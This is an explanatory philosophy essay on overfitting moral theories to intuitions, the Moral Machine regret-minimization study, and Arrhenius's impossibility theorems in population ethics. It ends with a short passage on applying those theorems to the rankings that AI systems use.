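A theory that has survived many repairs may agree with every known verdict, but this can be a bad sign. Williamson explains why with an example from curve-fitting. Suppose scientists measure a quantity y at n different values of x. There is always a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less that passes through all n points:

y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ.

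It has n adjustable numbers, one for each measurement, so it fits the mistaken measurements as perfectly as the correct ones.

Suppose the truth is y = x, and someone measures y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Four measurements are correct, but the one at x = 3 is 4 instead of 3. A polynomial of degree 4 passes through all five points, while the best-fitting straight line, y = x + 0.2, misses every one.

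| x | True value | Degree-4 polynomial | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 52 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 134 | 8.2 |

One small mistake has ruined the polynomial's predictions, and adding a correct measurement at x = 6 doesn't help much. The polynomial of degree 5 that passes through all six points predicts −8 at x = 7, while the previous polynomial predicted 52. In Williamson's general description of this pattern, each new set of data requires a more complicated curve, and the curves swing about instead of settling down.

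The straight line also shows a scientist which measurement to repeat, because it misses the bad one by 0.8 and the others by only 0.2. The polynomial fits every measurement exactly, so it doesn't show which one is bad.

Suppose the desire theory has five optional clauses, each of which reverses the verdict on a different one of five cases. There are 32 combinations of clauses and 32 possible patterns of verdicts, so one version will fit whatever people think about the cases. That version's fit with those five cases is therefore no evidence that it is true.

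Counting adjustable numbers is only a rough guide, as Williamson admits. A wave has just three, for its height, frequency and starting point, but a wave of high enough frequency can pass close to all sorts of data. A good fit means very little if fitting the data is too easy.

Williamson's main philosophical example is the search for a definition of knowledge. After philosophers found counterexamples to "justified true belief", they spent decades amending it, adding conditions with "and" when a definition let in too much and alternatives with "or" when it left out too much. Each change tended to cause problems elsewhere, and the definitions grew so complicated that ordinary speakers could hardly understand them, even though they were supposed to capture what those speakers meant by "know". Williamson compares them to the epicycles of ancient astronomy and to what Lakatos called degenerating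 research programmes.

He doubts that these philosophers ever rejected a correct definition, because he suspects that none exists. He thinks even the original definition showed signs of overfitting, since it combined conditions that have little to do with one another. For a desire theorist, a long series of repairs may likewise mean that the theory needs one more clause, or that the whole project is mistaken.

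Some additions to a theory do succeed. In the 1950s logicians were trying to model the words "possibly" and "necessarily". A simpler approach by Rudolf Carnap worked poorly. Saul Kripke's models added a set of possible worlds, and later a relation that determines which worlds are possible relative to which others. These additions made the models more flexible, but they also proved useful outside logic, in linguistics, computer science and economics. Williamson thinks there is no formula for when to stop adding parameters, but that researchers should at least count each one as a disadvantage.

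### Overfitting in ethics

In *Why health is not special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) applies curve-fitting to moral intuitions. The more error we expect in them, he argues, the simpler and less dependent on context our moral principles should be. Distrusting our intuitions enough might lead us to something as simple as utilitarianism, though he doesn't think it has to.

Suppose we put the odds at 20 to 1 against some exception to a simple principle being real. Each independent verdict in favour of the exception multiplies the odds that it is real by r/(1 − r), where r is the chance that a verdict is correct. The table shows how many such verdicts it takes to make the exception more likely than not.

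| Chance that a verdict is correct | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 60% | 8 |

People who trust their intuitions will therefore accept many exceptions that sceptics reject, even if both start with the same principle and the same cases. Hanson's argument is also a reason to find out which intuitions are unreliable. Someone who distrusts intuitions about distant strangers but trusts intuitions about pain has reason to simplify only the part of the theory about strangers. McIntyre pointed out that choosing a simpler theory does not remove an error that most verdicts share.

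In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers gives the fullest account of the problem in ethics. She distinguishes moral laws, which make acts right or wrong, from moral models, which only predict which acts are right or wrong. Suppose the law is that we should do whatever will in fact have the best results. Nobody can apply this law directly, but "do what you expect to have the best results" could be a good model of it. A useful model can be simplified or even false in places, as models in biology often are.

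Powers takes her example of an overfitted model from Kant. His principle that we should treat humanity in every person as an end, and never merely as a means, makes no distinction between men and women. Yet he accepted that the husband was superior to the wife. Powers suggests that we can understand this as an extra parameter that makes the principle fit what people around him thought about marriage. She doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.

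She identifies four faults in models like this. The additions are unprincipled, because their only justification is that they produce the desired verdict. A model with enough of them could fit any set of opinions, so the connections it seems to reveal may not exist. It also predicts badly, and in this example the extra parameter would also make unequal pay and unequal public roles count as acceptable. Finally, the model can't help anyone notice bad data. If Kant had kept his principle rigid, its conflict with the marriage customs of his time might have led him to question the customs.

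Powers thinks philosophers still take this risk. In the familiar trolley cases, someone can save five people by pushing a person in front of the trolley or by diverting it towards one person. Frances Kamm adds a case in which a tractor also threatens the five, and diverting the trolley sends it into a person whose body stops the tractor. In a further version, a switch stops the tractor instead. Philosophers then revise their principles to fit verdicts about these cases too.

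Scientists have several ways to prevent overfitting, but Powers doubts that many of them suit ethics. Scientists can set aside some data and test the model on it, but moral philosophers may not have enough good verdicts to spare or know which ones to set aside. Scientists can also prefer the simpler model, but she would use simplicity only to choose between models that are equal in every other relevant way. Agreement among models doesn't help much, since the best moral models agree about easy cases and disagree about hard ones. She also thinks that telling philosophers to fit only correct verdicts is useless, and that telling them to give up intuitions is too drastic.

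She proposes that philosophers give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. Her students can invent new counterexamples to the "justified true belief" account of knowledge within five minutes, which suggests that those counterexamples share a simple recipe. "Harm one person to save many" likewise generates both well-known trolley cases, but the tractors seem to need a separate rule. If a model gives an odd result for the tractors, it may be better not to revise it.

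The proposal seems helpful, but it has limits. Powers admits that she can't say exactly how simple a rule must be, and that an odd case may be important for other reasons. Her advice also suits models better than laws, since a true law has to cover the odd cases too. Anyone who proposes hedonism as the truth about value, rather than as a useful approximation, can't ignore a case because it is strange.

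Parfit's cases do well by her standard. We can construct as many cases like the stranger as we like from the description "someone wants a thing, it happens, and they never find out". The drug case fits the description "give someone a strong desire and then satisfy it", and Parfit says that countless actual cases resemble it in essentials. A desire theorist therefore can't treat either case as a mere oddity.

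The philosopher Douglas Portmore denies that simplicity is a virtue in itself. He thinks the virtues of a good explanation are modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. He also thinks we are justified in believing that things are as they seem until we have grounds for doubt, so he starts with more trust in intuitions than Hanson does. Yet he warns against both overfitting and underfitting the data. A theory on which all outcomes are equally good is extremely simple, but it underfits because it ignores nearly all the judgments people make. One can therefore object to excess clauses without valuing simplicity for its own sake, because such clauses make a theory worse at predicting new cases.

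Another check is Kagan's demand that an exception should follow from something more general. The Success Theory makes an exception of desires about other people's lives. One possible reason is that an event can't benefit someone whose life it doesn't touch. We can test this reason on other cases, which we couldn't do with an unexplained exception. If "touch" means "affect the person's experience", the reason implies that a secret affair can be harmless, which contradicts the Success Theory. Its supporters then have to find a different reason or change their minds about the affair. But explanations have to stop somewhere, as Zhao pointed out in reply to Kagan, so the lack of a reason doesn't prove that an exception is false.

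### Separating mistakes from noise

With enough verdicts, researchers can do more than guess which ones are errors. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tried this on the Moral Machine. In this online experiment, people from more than two hundred countries made roughly forty million choices about whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 choices in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They wanted to describe people's judgements, which were about what a car should do, not about what is good in itself.

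Researchers first fit two models to the same data. One is a neural network, which can learn almost any pattern but is hard to interpret, and the other is a short formula that people can read. They look for the cases where the two models' predictions differ most, work out what those cases have in common, add a suitable term to the formula and fit it again. They repeat this until the two models predict about equally well, and then test any surprising findings in new experiments.

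The usual alternative is to compare the formula directly with people's answers. But answers contain noise. If f is the true pattern, g is the formula and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

average (answer − g)² = average (f − g)² + σ².

When researchers look for the largest errors among many cases, they will often find the cases with the most noise. Comparing g with the network's predictions, f̂, gives

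average (f̂ − g)² = average (f − g)² + 2 × average (f − g)(f̂ − f) + average (f̂ − f)².

This comparison is the better guide if the last two terms add up to less than σ². These terms shrink as the network learns from more data. Since nobody knows f, Agrawal and colleagues took it as a sign that they had enough data when the network began to outperform the formula.

Their formula gave each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a fixed worth. It added up the worth of everyone on each side and subtracted penalties if saving that side required the car to swerve or if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. If the totals are L and R, then

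P(save the left side) = eᴸ / (eᴸ + eᴿ).

The formula's prediction was furthest from people's answers in a choice between four humans and four animals. Of 649 participants, 99.4% let the car kill the humans, while the formula had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the 99.4% as noise. Chance variation could hardly produce such a gap among 649 people, so a fault in recording their answers seems more likely. Either way, adding a clause to explain the figure would have meant fitting an error.

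The largest conflicts between the formula and the network were more useful. They concerned humans crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. In one dilemma, the formula predicted that 69.9% of people would let the car kill the human, but the network predicted 27.2% and the actual figure was 30.1%. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule in favour of humans over animals, and then others based on age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of people. Later rounds added finer distinctions and combinations of rules.

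| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Rules about swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Worth of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| After one round of repair | 76.0% |
| After two rounds | 76.4% |
| After three rounds | 76.4% |
| After four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Always giving the most popular answer to each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, but the most popular answers were identified from the same data used to score them. The four rounds of repair corrected about 12 predictions in every thousand, which was enough to match the network. The final formula is still readable, though no longer short.

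Agrawal and colleagues then published their predictions and recruited 2,086 people for three experiments to test them. When participants chose between a human and a dog, they saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other humans. They also blamed a group less for crossing illegally if it consisted only of children, although one of the four predicted differences was not statistically significant. The third experiment confirmed that when it was unclear whether someone was crossing legally, people were less willing to give men and unfit people the benefit of the doubt.

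To predict people's choices, Agrawal and colleagues had to stop applying the rule in favour of humans to criminals, which they interpret as dehumanisation. This exception correctly describes the participants, but as part of a theory of what is valuable it may repeat a prejudice, much as Kant's extra parameter did. The method's main limitation for anyone seeking a normative theory is that the network can distinguish stable patterns from noise but can't identify a widely shared moral mistake, since that is also a stable pattern.

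Later work has automated much of the procedure. Centaur is a language model trained on data from many psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* used it in place of the specially trained network to improve a model of how people choose between options with several features. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) then had another language model write the repairs. Their participants used four experts' ratings to judge which of two imaginary products was better. On a measure where lower is better, the repaired models averaged 80.7 after five rounds and the best scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Many of the repairs gave extra weight to the most reliable expert.

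This work is about products rather than morality, and it depends on how reliable Centaur is. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur's developers compared it with too narrow a range of psychological models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in the training data may account for some of Centaur's success. If so, an automated procedure could copy those regularities into a theory. Agrawal and colleagues had people choose each new term, partly to avoid this kind of mistake.

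### When to repair, abandon or keep a theory

Theorists should check a critic's argument before changing their theory. The critic who raised the cherry pie example confused what is good in itself with what is good overall. Desire theorists who responded by moving to a theory of ideal desires unnecessarily took on the problems of caviar and contemptuous advisers.

If the argument is sound, the next step is to examine the verdict. It is reasonable to keep a simple theory and doubt a verdict when very similar cases support the opposite verdict, as they did for the 649 people who apparently preferred animals to humans, or when a known bias would produce the verdict whether or not it was true. Neither condition seems to hold for the stranger on the train. If we replace the stranger with a distant village or an unknown animal, the recovery still doesn't seem to benefit Parfit.

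Repair makes sense when someone has found the assumption that failed and the new version gives plausible verdicts on cases that had no part in its design. Powers worries that moral philosophers have too few verdicts to set some aside for testing, but they can invent new cases. Someone who repairs a theory could write down the new version and ask a colleague who hasn't seen it for ten more cases made with the same recipe. Parfit's appeal to global preferences would do well on variations of the drug case but badly on any case involving animals, so it needs at least one more change.

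It is reasonable to abandon a theory when its repairs keep creating new counterexamples, the repairs solve no other problems, and a rival theory does better. After forty years, the attempts to deal with the stranger meet the first two conditions fairly well. The Success Theory can't account for the sports fan, and the awareness requirement can't explain what is bad about the secret affair. It is less clear that a rival does better, since hedonism can't explain what is bad about the affair either, and a theory that lists goods has to explain how something can benefit a person who will never care about it. Until one of these rivals does better, a desire theorist can reasonably leave the stranger as an unsolved problem, but shouldn't add a clause whose only purpose is to exclude him.

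## What repeated failure shows, with population ethics as the case

Forty years of failed repairs give us some reason to doubt that any version of the desire theory is right. The third commenter in the LessWrong thread made a similar but broader claim, that many clever people had looked for a simple account of human values and none had found a good one. Their failure is stronger evidence against such an account the more likely they were to find it if it existed. Someone who searches a small flat for a cat and doesn't see it can be fairly sure that the cat is out, but a glance into a forest tells them almost nothing about whether there is a cat in it.

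### Counting failed attempts

Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a true and simple theory exists, and let q be the chance that any one attempt finds it if it does. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the theory exists after n failures is

p(1 − q)ⁿ / (p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the theory exists and, if it exists, each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. After 20 failures, the probability that it exists falls to about 11%. Someone who started at 10%, perhaps because of the argument from evolution, would end at about 1%.

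This calculation assumes that people recognise the true theory when they find it. But in the earlier example of 30 fallible verdicts, philosophers who rejected a theory after one apparent counterexample would reject the true one 79% of the time. Each attempt then has only about a 2% chance of finding and accepting the true theory, and 20 failures lower the probability only to about 39%. If nobody reconsiders rejected theories, the probability after 20 failures is about 45%, and further failures cannot bring it below 44%, because the true theory may already have been rejected.

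The inference is even weaker when some attempts are variants of others. If the 20 attempts are four ideas with five versions of each, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, then n should be 4.

| Probability that a simple theory exists, starting from 50% | 20 independent attempts | 4 ideas, 5 versions of each |
|---|---|---|
| People always recognise the true theory | 11% | 40% |
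| People discard it 79% of the time | 39% | 48% |

Copying seems to be common. A commenter on *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (Spears 2021), a forum post about population ethics, described philosophy as prone to "industries", in which people keep refining solutions to a problem without questioning its framing. The commenter's main example was the long search for a definition of knowledge. A hundred papers from one such industry may provide only as much evidence as a few independent attempts.

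Nobody knows q either. Suppose q is equally likely to be 10% or, if the problem is much harder than it looks, 1%. Twenty failures then lower the probability of a simple theory to about 32% and raise the probability that the problem is much harder than it looks from 50% to 62%.

The third commenter's argument also needs a comparison with complex theories, because nobody has found a complex theory that satisfies most philosophers either. If people had searched equally well for both kinds, their failures would leave the odds between them unchanged. The failures count more against simple theories only because simple theories are fewer and easier to test, so people were more likely to find the right one if it was simple. Suppose each attempt had a 10% chance of finding the true theory if it was simple, but only a 1% chance if it was complex. Then 20 failed attempts of each kind would change even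 odds to about 1 to 7 against a simple theory. That change is substantial, but too small to justify ignoring simple theories.

### The no alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes draw a more hopeful conclusion from a failed search. From the 1980s on, particle physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass, long before an experiment confirmed it. They were confident partly because nobody had found another theory that could account for the data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that such reasoning can be sound.

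Their argument has two steps. If a theory has few alternatives, people are less likely to find one, so a long search that finds none is evidence that there are few. And if there are few, scientists are more likely to have already found an adequate theory. The failed search therefore makes the existing theory more probable, even though the theory doesn't predict that failure.

The proof assumes that a failed search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. It also assumes that extra alternatives never make it harder to find one, and never make the existing theory more likely to be adequate. Finally, it assumes that nobody is certain in advance how many alternatives there are. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, draws attention to the assumption about the problem's difficulty and proves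 a more general theorem.

How much a failed search for alternatives supports a theory depends on how likely the search was to find one if any existed. Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or three, with equal probability, and that its chance of being adequate is 80% if there are none and 20% if there are three. Its probability is 50% before the search. If the search had a 50% chance of finding an alternative when three existed, finding none raises the theory's probability to 60%. If the problem is so hard that this chance was only 10%, the probability rises to about 52%. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search may support the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for us more strongly than it supports the theory.

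A pluralist could use the argument to defend a list of goods, on the grounds that nobody has found a satisfactory simple alternative, but it is hard to say how much support this would give. Physicists can check how often similar theories have gone on to pass experimental tests, and treat a good record as a sign that alternatives are scarce. Dawid and colleagues note that philosophical theories have no such record. Tushar Menon objected that even in science the argument matters only if one starts with contrived beliefs about the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required beliefs are plausible in a successful research field, but few people would describe the search for a theory of value that way.

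Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that something other than empirical evidence can confirm a theory. This matters less for theories of value, since their supporters seldom have empirical evidence to offer. The philosopher Kyle Stanford raises a more worrying objection when he argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, thinks this problem of unconceived alternatives reveals something deep about science. If physicists with laboratories overlook good theories for generations, moral philosophers may well do the same.

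### Theory X

Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is a better place to study failure because philosophers have proved results there about theories nobody has thought of. Parfit set out the field's main problems in *Reasons and Persons* and gave the name "Theory X" to the undiscovered theory that would solve them.

In what follows, a number stands for how well a person's whole life goes for them. A life at 100 is excellent, a life at 1 is barely worth living, a life at 0 is neutral, and a life below 0 is worse than neutral.

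The shortest candidate is total utilitarianism. Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people at level 1, whose only pleasures are potatoes and Muzak, have a total of 2 trillion, so total utilitarianism implies that the second population is better. Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the general claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. Arrhenius (2021), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, notes that Henry Sidgwick had already seen this implication in 1874.

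The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion by ranking outcomes by average welfare, so an average of 100 beats an average of 1. Parfit objected with a case he called Hell Three. Most people have lives much worse than nothing, and the tyrants who torment them promise that any children they have will suffer slightly less. If a million people have welfare of −100 and they have a million children at −99, the average rises to −99.5. The average view therefore implies that creating these tormented children makes the outcome better.

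The average view also gives strange results when everyone who already exists is happy. If a thousand people at 100 have a thousand children at 80, the average falls to 90. If ten people at −100 come into existence instead, the average falls only to about 98. The view therefore implies that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than people whose lives are good for them, which Arrhenius (2000) calls the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

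The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a critical-level view. It subtracts a fixed amount k from each person's welfare before adding:

value = (u₁ − k) + (u₂ − k) + … + (uₙ − k).

With a critical level of 20, each life at 1 contributes −19, so even two trillion of them can't outweigh an excellent population. But adding 50 people at −100 contributes 50 × (−120) = −6,000, while adding 1,000 people at 10 contributes 1,000 × (−10) = −10,000. The view therefore implies that adding the 50 terrible lives is better than adding the 1,000 lives worth living. Any other positive critical level has the same problem, because enough lives just below it count as worse than any given number of terrible ones.

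The critical-level view can even rank an outcome lower when it has more people and all of them are better off. If the critical level is 20, a hundred people at welfare level 5 have a value of −1,500, while two hundred people at level 10 have a value of −2,000.

Yew-Kwang Ng's theory, which he named X′ after Parfit's, is a compromise between the total and average views. It multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population, but ever more slowly:

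value = (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) × average welfare, where k is between 0 and 1.

With k = 0.9, the multiplier never exceeds 10, so large populations are ranked almost entirely by their average welfare. Suppose one person exists, with welfare 100. After adding two people at 1, the value is 2.71 × 34, or about 92. After adding one person at −1 instead, it is 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94. Ng's theory therefore leads to the sadistic conclusion too.

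Theodore Sider tried discounting each person separately. In his formula, the happiest person counts in full, the next happiest counts k times as much, the next k² times, and so on, with a similar rule for people below 0. With k = 0.5, a population of two people at 50 has a value of 50 + 25 = 75. If one rises to 60 and the other falls to 35, the value rises to 60 + 17.5 = 77.5, although the total is lower and the distribution less equal. Sider rejected the formula for this reason, but thought a satisfactory compromise might be "just around the bend".

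On the search model, these failures show little, because Ng's and Sider's formulas are two ways of combining the same two ingredients, and the critical-level view is the total view with one extra parameter. An optimist in 1991 could reasonably have expected someone to find a better formula.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius proved that it won't, if a better formula must satisfy certain conditions that almost everyone finds plausible. He has several theorems of this kind. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley describes the simplest as a more compelling version of a paradox of Parfit's. The theorem has four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal.

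- **Quality.** There is at least one population of people with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population of people with very low positive welfare, however large.
- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make an outcome worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** For any group of well-off people, and any lower level of welfare, there is some number of people at that lower level for which equality would be at least as good. Equality here means that everyone in both groups has the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two.
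- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one of them is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

Quality rules out the repugnant conclusion. The proof that no theory can satisfy all four conditions needs only four populations:

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 people at 101 and 200,000 people at 1 |
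| B | 201,000 people at 2 |
| C | 201,000 people at 3 |

Suppose that A is a population of the sort Quality requires, and that 200,000 people are enough for Inequality Aversion to apply. In A+, the original people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living, so by Dominance Addition, A+ is not worse than A. By Inequality Aversion, B is at least as good as A+. By Egalitarian Dominance, C is better than B, so C is also better than A+. But everyone in C has very low welfare, so by Quality, A is at least as good as C. So A is better than A+, which contradicts the first step.

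The proof does not depend on the particular numbers. If someone thinks that only a population of ten billion could satisfy Quality, or that Inequality Aversion requires a trillion people at 1, the proof works the same way with larger populations.

This is quite different from a list of failures. The proof doesn't mention any formula, and covers every way of ranking populations, including rankings that nobody has thought of and rankings too long to write down. Adding parameters, exceptions or further principles can't help, because the longer theory still has to rank A, A+, B and C. Each of the theories above gives up one condition, as does the view that only suffering matters:

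| Theory | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Total view | Quality |
| Average view | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 20 | Dominance Addition |
| Ng's Theory X′ | Dominance Addition |
| Sider's formula | Inequality Aversion |
| Only suffering matters | Egalitarian Dominance, if nobody in B or C suffers |

The longer theories violate as many of the four conditions as the one-line theories do, so the repugnant conclusion does not show that the total view's simplicity is at fault. If there is a true theory, it violates at least one of these conditions, so violating one is not in itself evidence that a theory is false. An opponent of the total view has to argue that Quality is more plausible than the condition that some rival gives up.

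Pluralist theories, such as the five-value theory, count other values besides welfare. Arrhenius argues that this doesn't avoid the theorem, because we can restrict the comparison to populations that are equal in every value except welfare. The theorem then applies as long as welfare matters when nothing else differs.

A pluralist may doubt that such populations are possible, because people whose lives are barely worth living could hardly have as much knowledge and friendship as people whose lives are excellent. But Arrhenius points out that a life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering could be barely worth living. People with such lives could have had all the friendship and knowledge anyone wants.

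The theorem concerns only how to weigh the welfare of different people. It leaves open what welfare is, so it applies equally to hedonists, desire theorists and people who favour a list of goods. It doesn't help a hedonist with Nozick's experience machine or Ross's two universes, where a longer theory can easily give the verdict that most people prefer.

### Giving up a condition

If the conditions can't all be true, the natural response is to find the false one. Philosophers faced this choice even before Arrhenius. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson summarise Ng's 1989 result that any plausible ranking must either imply the repugnant conclusion or violate one of two other conditions. One of these is the Mere Addition Principle, that extra people with positive welfare do not by themselves make an outcome worse. Several economists and philosophers gave it up because adding people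 at welfare level 1 to a population at level 100 creates great inequality.

Dominance Addition is harder to give up, because it applies only when the original people also gain. Inequality Aversion looks less plausible, since a thousand people fall from 101 to 2 in the move from A+ to B. But Arrhenius derives it from a condition he calls Non-Elitism, which requires only that gains to some number of the worst-off people can make up for a slight loss to one of the best-off, if the gains are at least as large as the loss. Repeating this trade many times leads from A+ to B, so anyone who rejects Inequality Aversion must also reject one of these small trades.

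The derivation assumes that a finite number of slight steps leads from excellent lives to lives barely worth living. Arrhenius mentions that Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson have challenged this assumption. On a theory with a gap in the scale, some goods, such as deep friendship, are worth more than any quantity of Muzak, and at some point losing such a good is not a slight loss. Such a theory could reject Inequality Aversion without rejecting a trade that is really small. But its defenders would need to explain where the gap is and why a minute more or less on one side of it makes such a difference. The earlier warning about "small changes don't matter" helps their case, because a gap can seem absurd even if it is real.

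Parfit suggested another way out in his last years. He thought some things are only imprecisely comparable. Being a successful writer might not be better for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be better for you than being a slightly less successful writer, although being the more successful writer is better than being the less successful one. So "not better than" is not transitive. Parfit proposed that B might be only imprecisely as good as A+, because B is more equal but the best things in people's lives are worse. The chain of comparisons from C back to A would then break.

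Arrhenius replies that the best things in life need not be worse in B. People in A+ and B could have exactly the same joys, with the suffering spread more evenly in B. Parfit distinguished two versions of the huge population in the repugnant conclusion. In "Drab Z", lives contain nothing but potatoes and Muzak. In "Roller-Coaster Z", they contain great goods and nearly as much that is terrible. His proposal doesn't seem to block the repugnant conclusion for Roller-Coaster Z, where nobody loses the best things. If Roller-Coaster Z, with everyone at welfare level 1, is better than an excellent population, then by Egalitarian Dominance a Drab Z of the same size with everyone at level 2 is better still. Parfit mentioned that roller-coaster lives raised questions but did not discuss them, and unless those questions are answered, his proposal fails for drab lives too.

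One can also deny that "better than" is transitive. Then C can be better than A+ and A at least as good as C without A being better than A+. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replies that the theorems can be restated in terms of what a person ought to choose, without appeal to transitivity. The result is then a situation in which every available choice is wrong, instead of a contradictory ranking. This is a little better than a contradiction, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose.

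A writer for the Center for Reducing Suffering rejects the claim that population ethics has no satisfactory theory, pointing out that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that improving some people's already good lives can outweigh suffering for others, which not everyone accepts. The objection to those theorems is fair, but the four-condition theorem doesn't need the assumption, because nobody in A, A+, B or C has negative welfare.

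*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) continues the search within economics and aims to avoid both conclusions while keeping the field's standard axioms. This doesn't conflict with Arrhenius's results. His theorem of 2000 has six conditions, two of which rule out the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, and a complete ranking that meets these two must violate at least one of the other four. One of those four rules out ranking an unequal population above a perfectly equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. Someone assessing a new proposal can therefore ask which condition it violates without waiting for a critic to find a counterexample.

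### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

The remaining option is to give up Quality. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, including Zuber, Venkatesh and Ng, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, that other features of a theory matter and may be decisive, and that the difficulty of avoiding the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They do not claim that the conclusion is true.

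Some of them think the judgment against the repugnant conclusion is unreliable, because people can't picture trillions of lives or see how many small goods add up to a large one. People may also imagine themselves in each population and prefer the one where they would be happier, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others say that no population that large could exist, so a theory that implies the conclusion may never recommend anything repugnant in practice. Still others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the conclusion to make sense.

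The explanation based on large numbers can be tested with smaller ones. The total view also implies that 1,001 people at 1 are better than ten people at 100. Most people can picture both groups, since the larger would fit in a concert hall. If people reject this implication just as strongly, trouble with large numbers is not the cause. They might still be picturing bad lives instead of barely good ones, which a survey could check by describing the lives in more detail.

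Torbjörn Tännsjö, who also signed the statement, argues in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) that the verdict counts against total views only if every instance of the conclusion seems repugnant. This demand looks too strong, because one false implication is enough to refute a theory. But if two instances differ only in details that shouldn't matter, and only one of them seems repugnant, those details probably cause the reaction.

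Rejecting the total view may not avoid the problem either. Zuber and colleagues cite work by Spears and Mark Budolfson showing that the average view has similar implications when people are added to an existing population. Suppose a thousand people already have a welfare of −100. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −98, while adding ten thousand people at 1 raises it to about −8. The average view therefore implies that adding the ten thousand drab lives is better.

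Critics in the discussion of Spears's post complained that the statement contained little new argument and relied on the standing of its signers. The 29 signatures are weaker evidence about the repugnant conclusion than they seem, since many of the signers have read and taught one another's arguments. But the statement claims only that the matter is open, and disagreement among experts is good evidence for that.

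Parfit came to think some of his own earlier reasoning was mistaken, because one can't justifiably reject a strong argument just by calling its conclusion implausible. Nagel's advice is nearly the opposite, to trust intuitions over arguments. The theorem is a problem for both views. Its conditions are intuitions too, so anyone who sides with intuition still has to decide which one to give up.

Giving up Quality doesn't end the difficulty. In his 2011 paper, Arrhenius proved a theorem that replaces Quality with a condition ruling out only what he calls the very repugnant conclusion. For example, a thousand people at welfare level 100 have a total of 100,000. A thousand people at −100 together with 201,000 people at 1 have a total of 101,000, so the second population is better on the total view. Someone who could accept a vast population of drab lives on its own may still reject it when it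 comes with a thousand terrible lives.

The other conditions of the 2011 theorem are weak as well. Besides Egalitarian Dominance and Non-Elitism, it requires that great gains for enough people can outweigh a slight loss for one. It also requires that there be some number of sufficiently bad lives that are no better to add than any number of good ones. It doesn't assume that every two populations are comparable, an assumption Arrhenius had needed in 2000. Egalitarian Dominance is the condition all six theorems in *Reconstructing Arrhenius* share, but it is also the one people are least willing to give up.

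Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can be justified. The first conclusion follows from the proof, given its assumptions, but the second doesn't, because a person can give up one belief and be justified in holding a theory that fits the rest. Set theorists, for example, replaced the principle that had led to contradictions without giving up on sets. However, they broadly agreed about what to replace, and there is still no such agreement in population ethics.

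### Rankings in AI systems

Eckersley, a computer scientist, applied these theorems to AI systems that make decisions about people's lives, such as those that help allocate medical care. Many AI systems rank outcomes with a utility function or something equivalent. If such a ranking covers all populations, it violates at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. This is true even if the system learns its ranking from human feedback instead of being given a formula, because the theorem doesn't depend on where a ranking comes from.

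Eckersley recommends building uncertainty into the objective, for example by letting the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. He proves that at least two comparisons in a cycle like the one from A to C and back must then be uncertain, because if only one were uncertain, transitivity would settle it.

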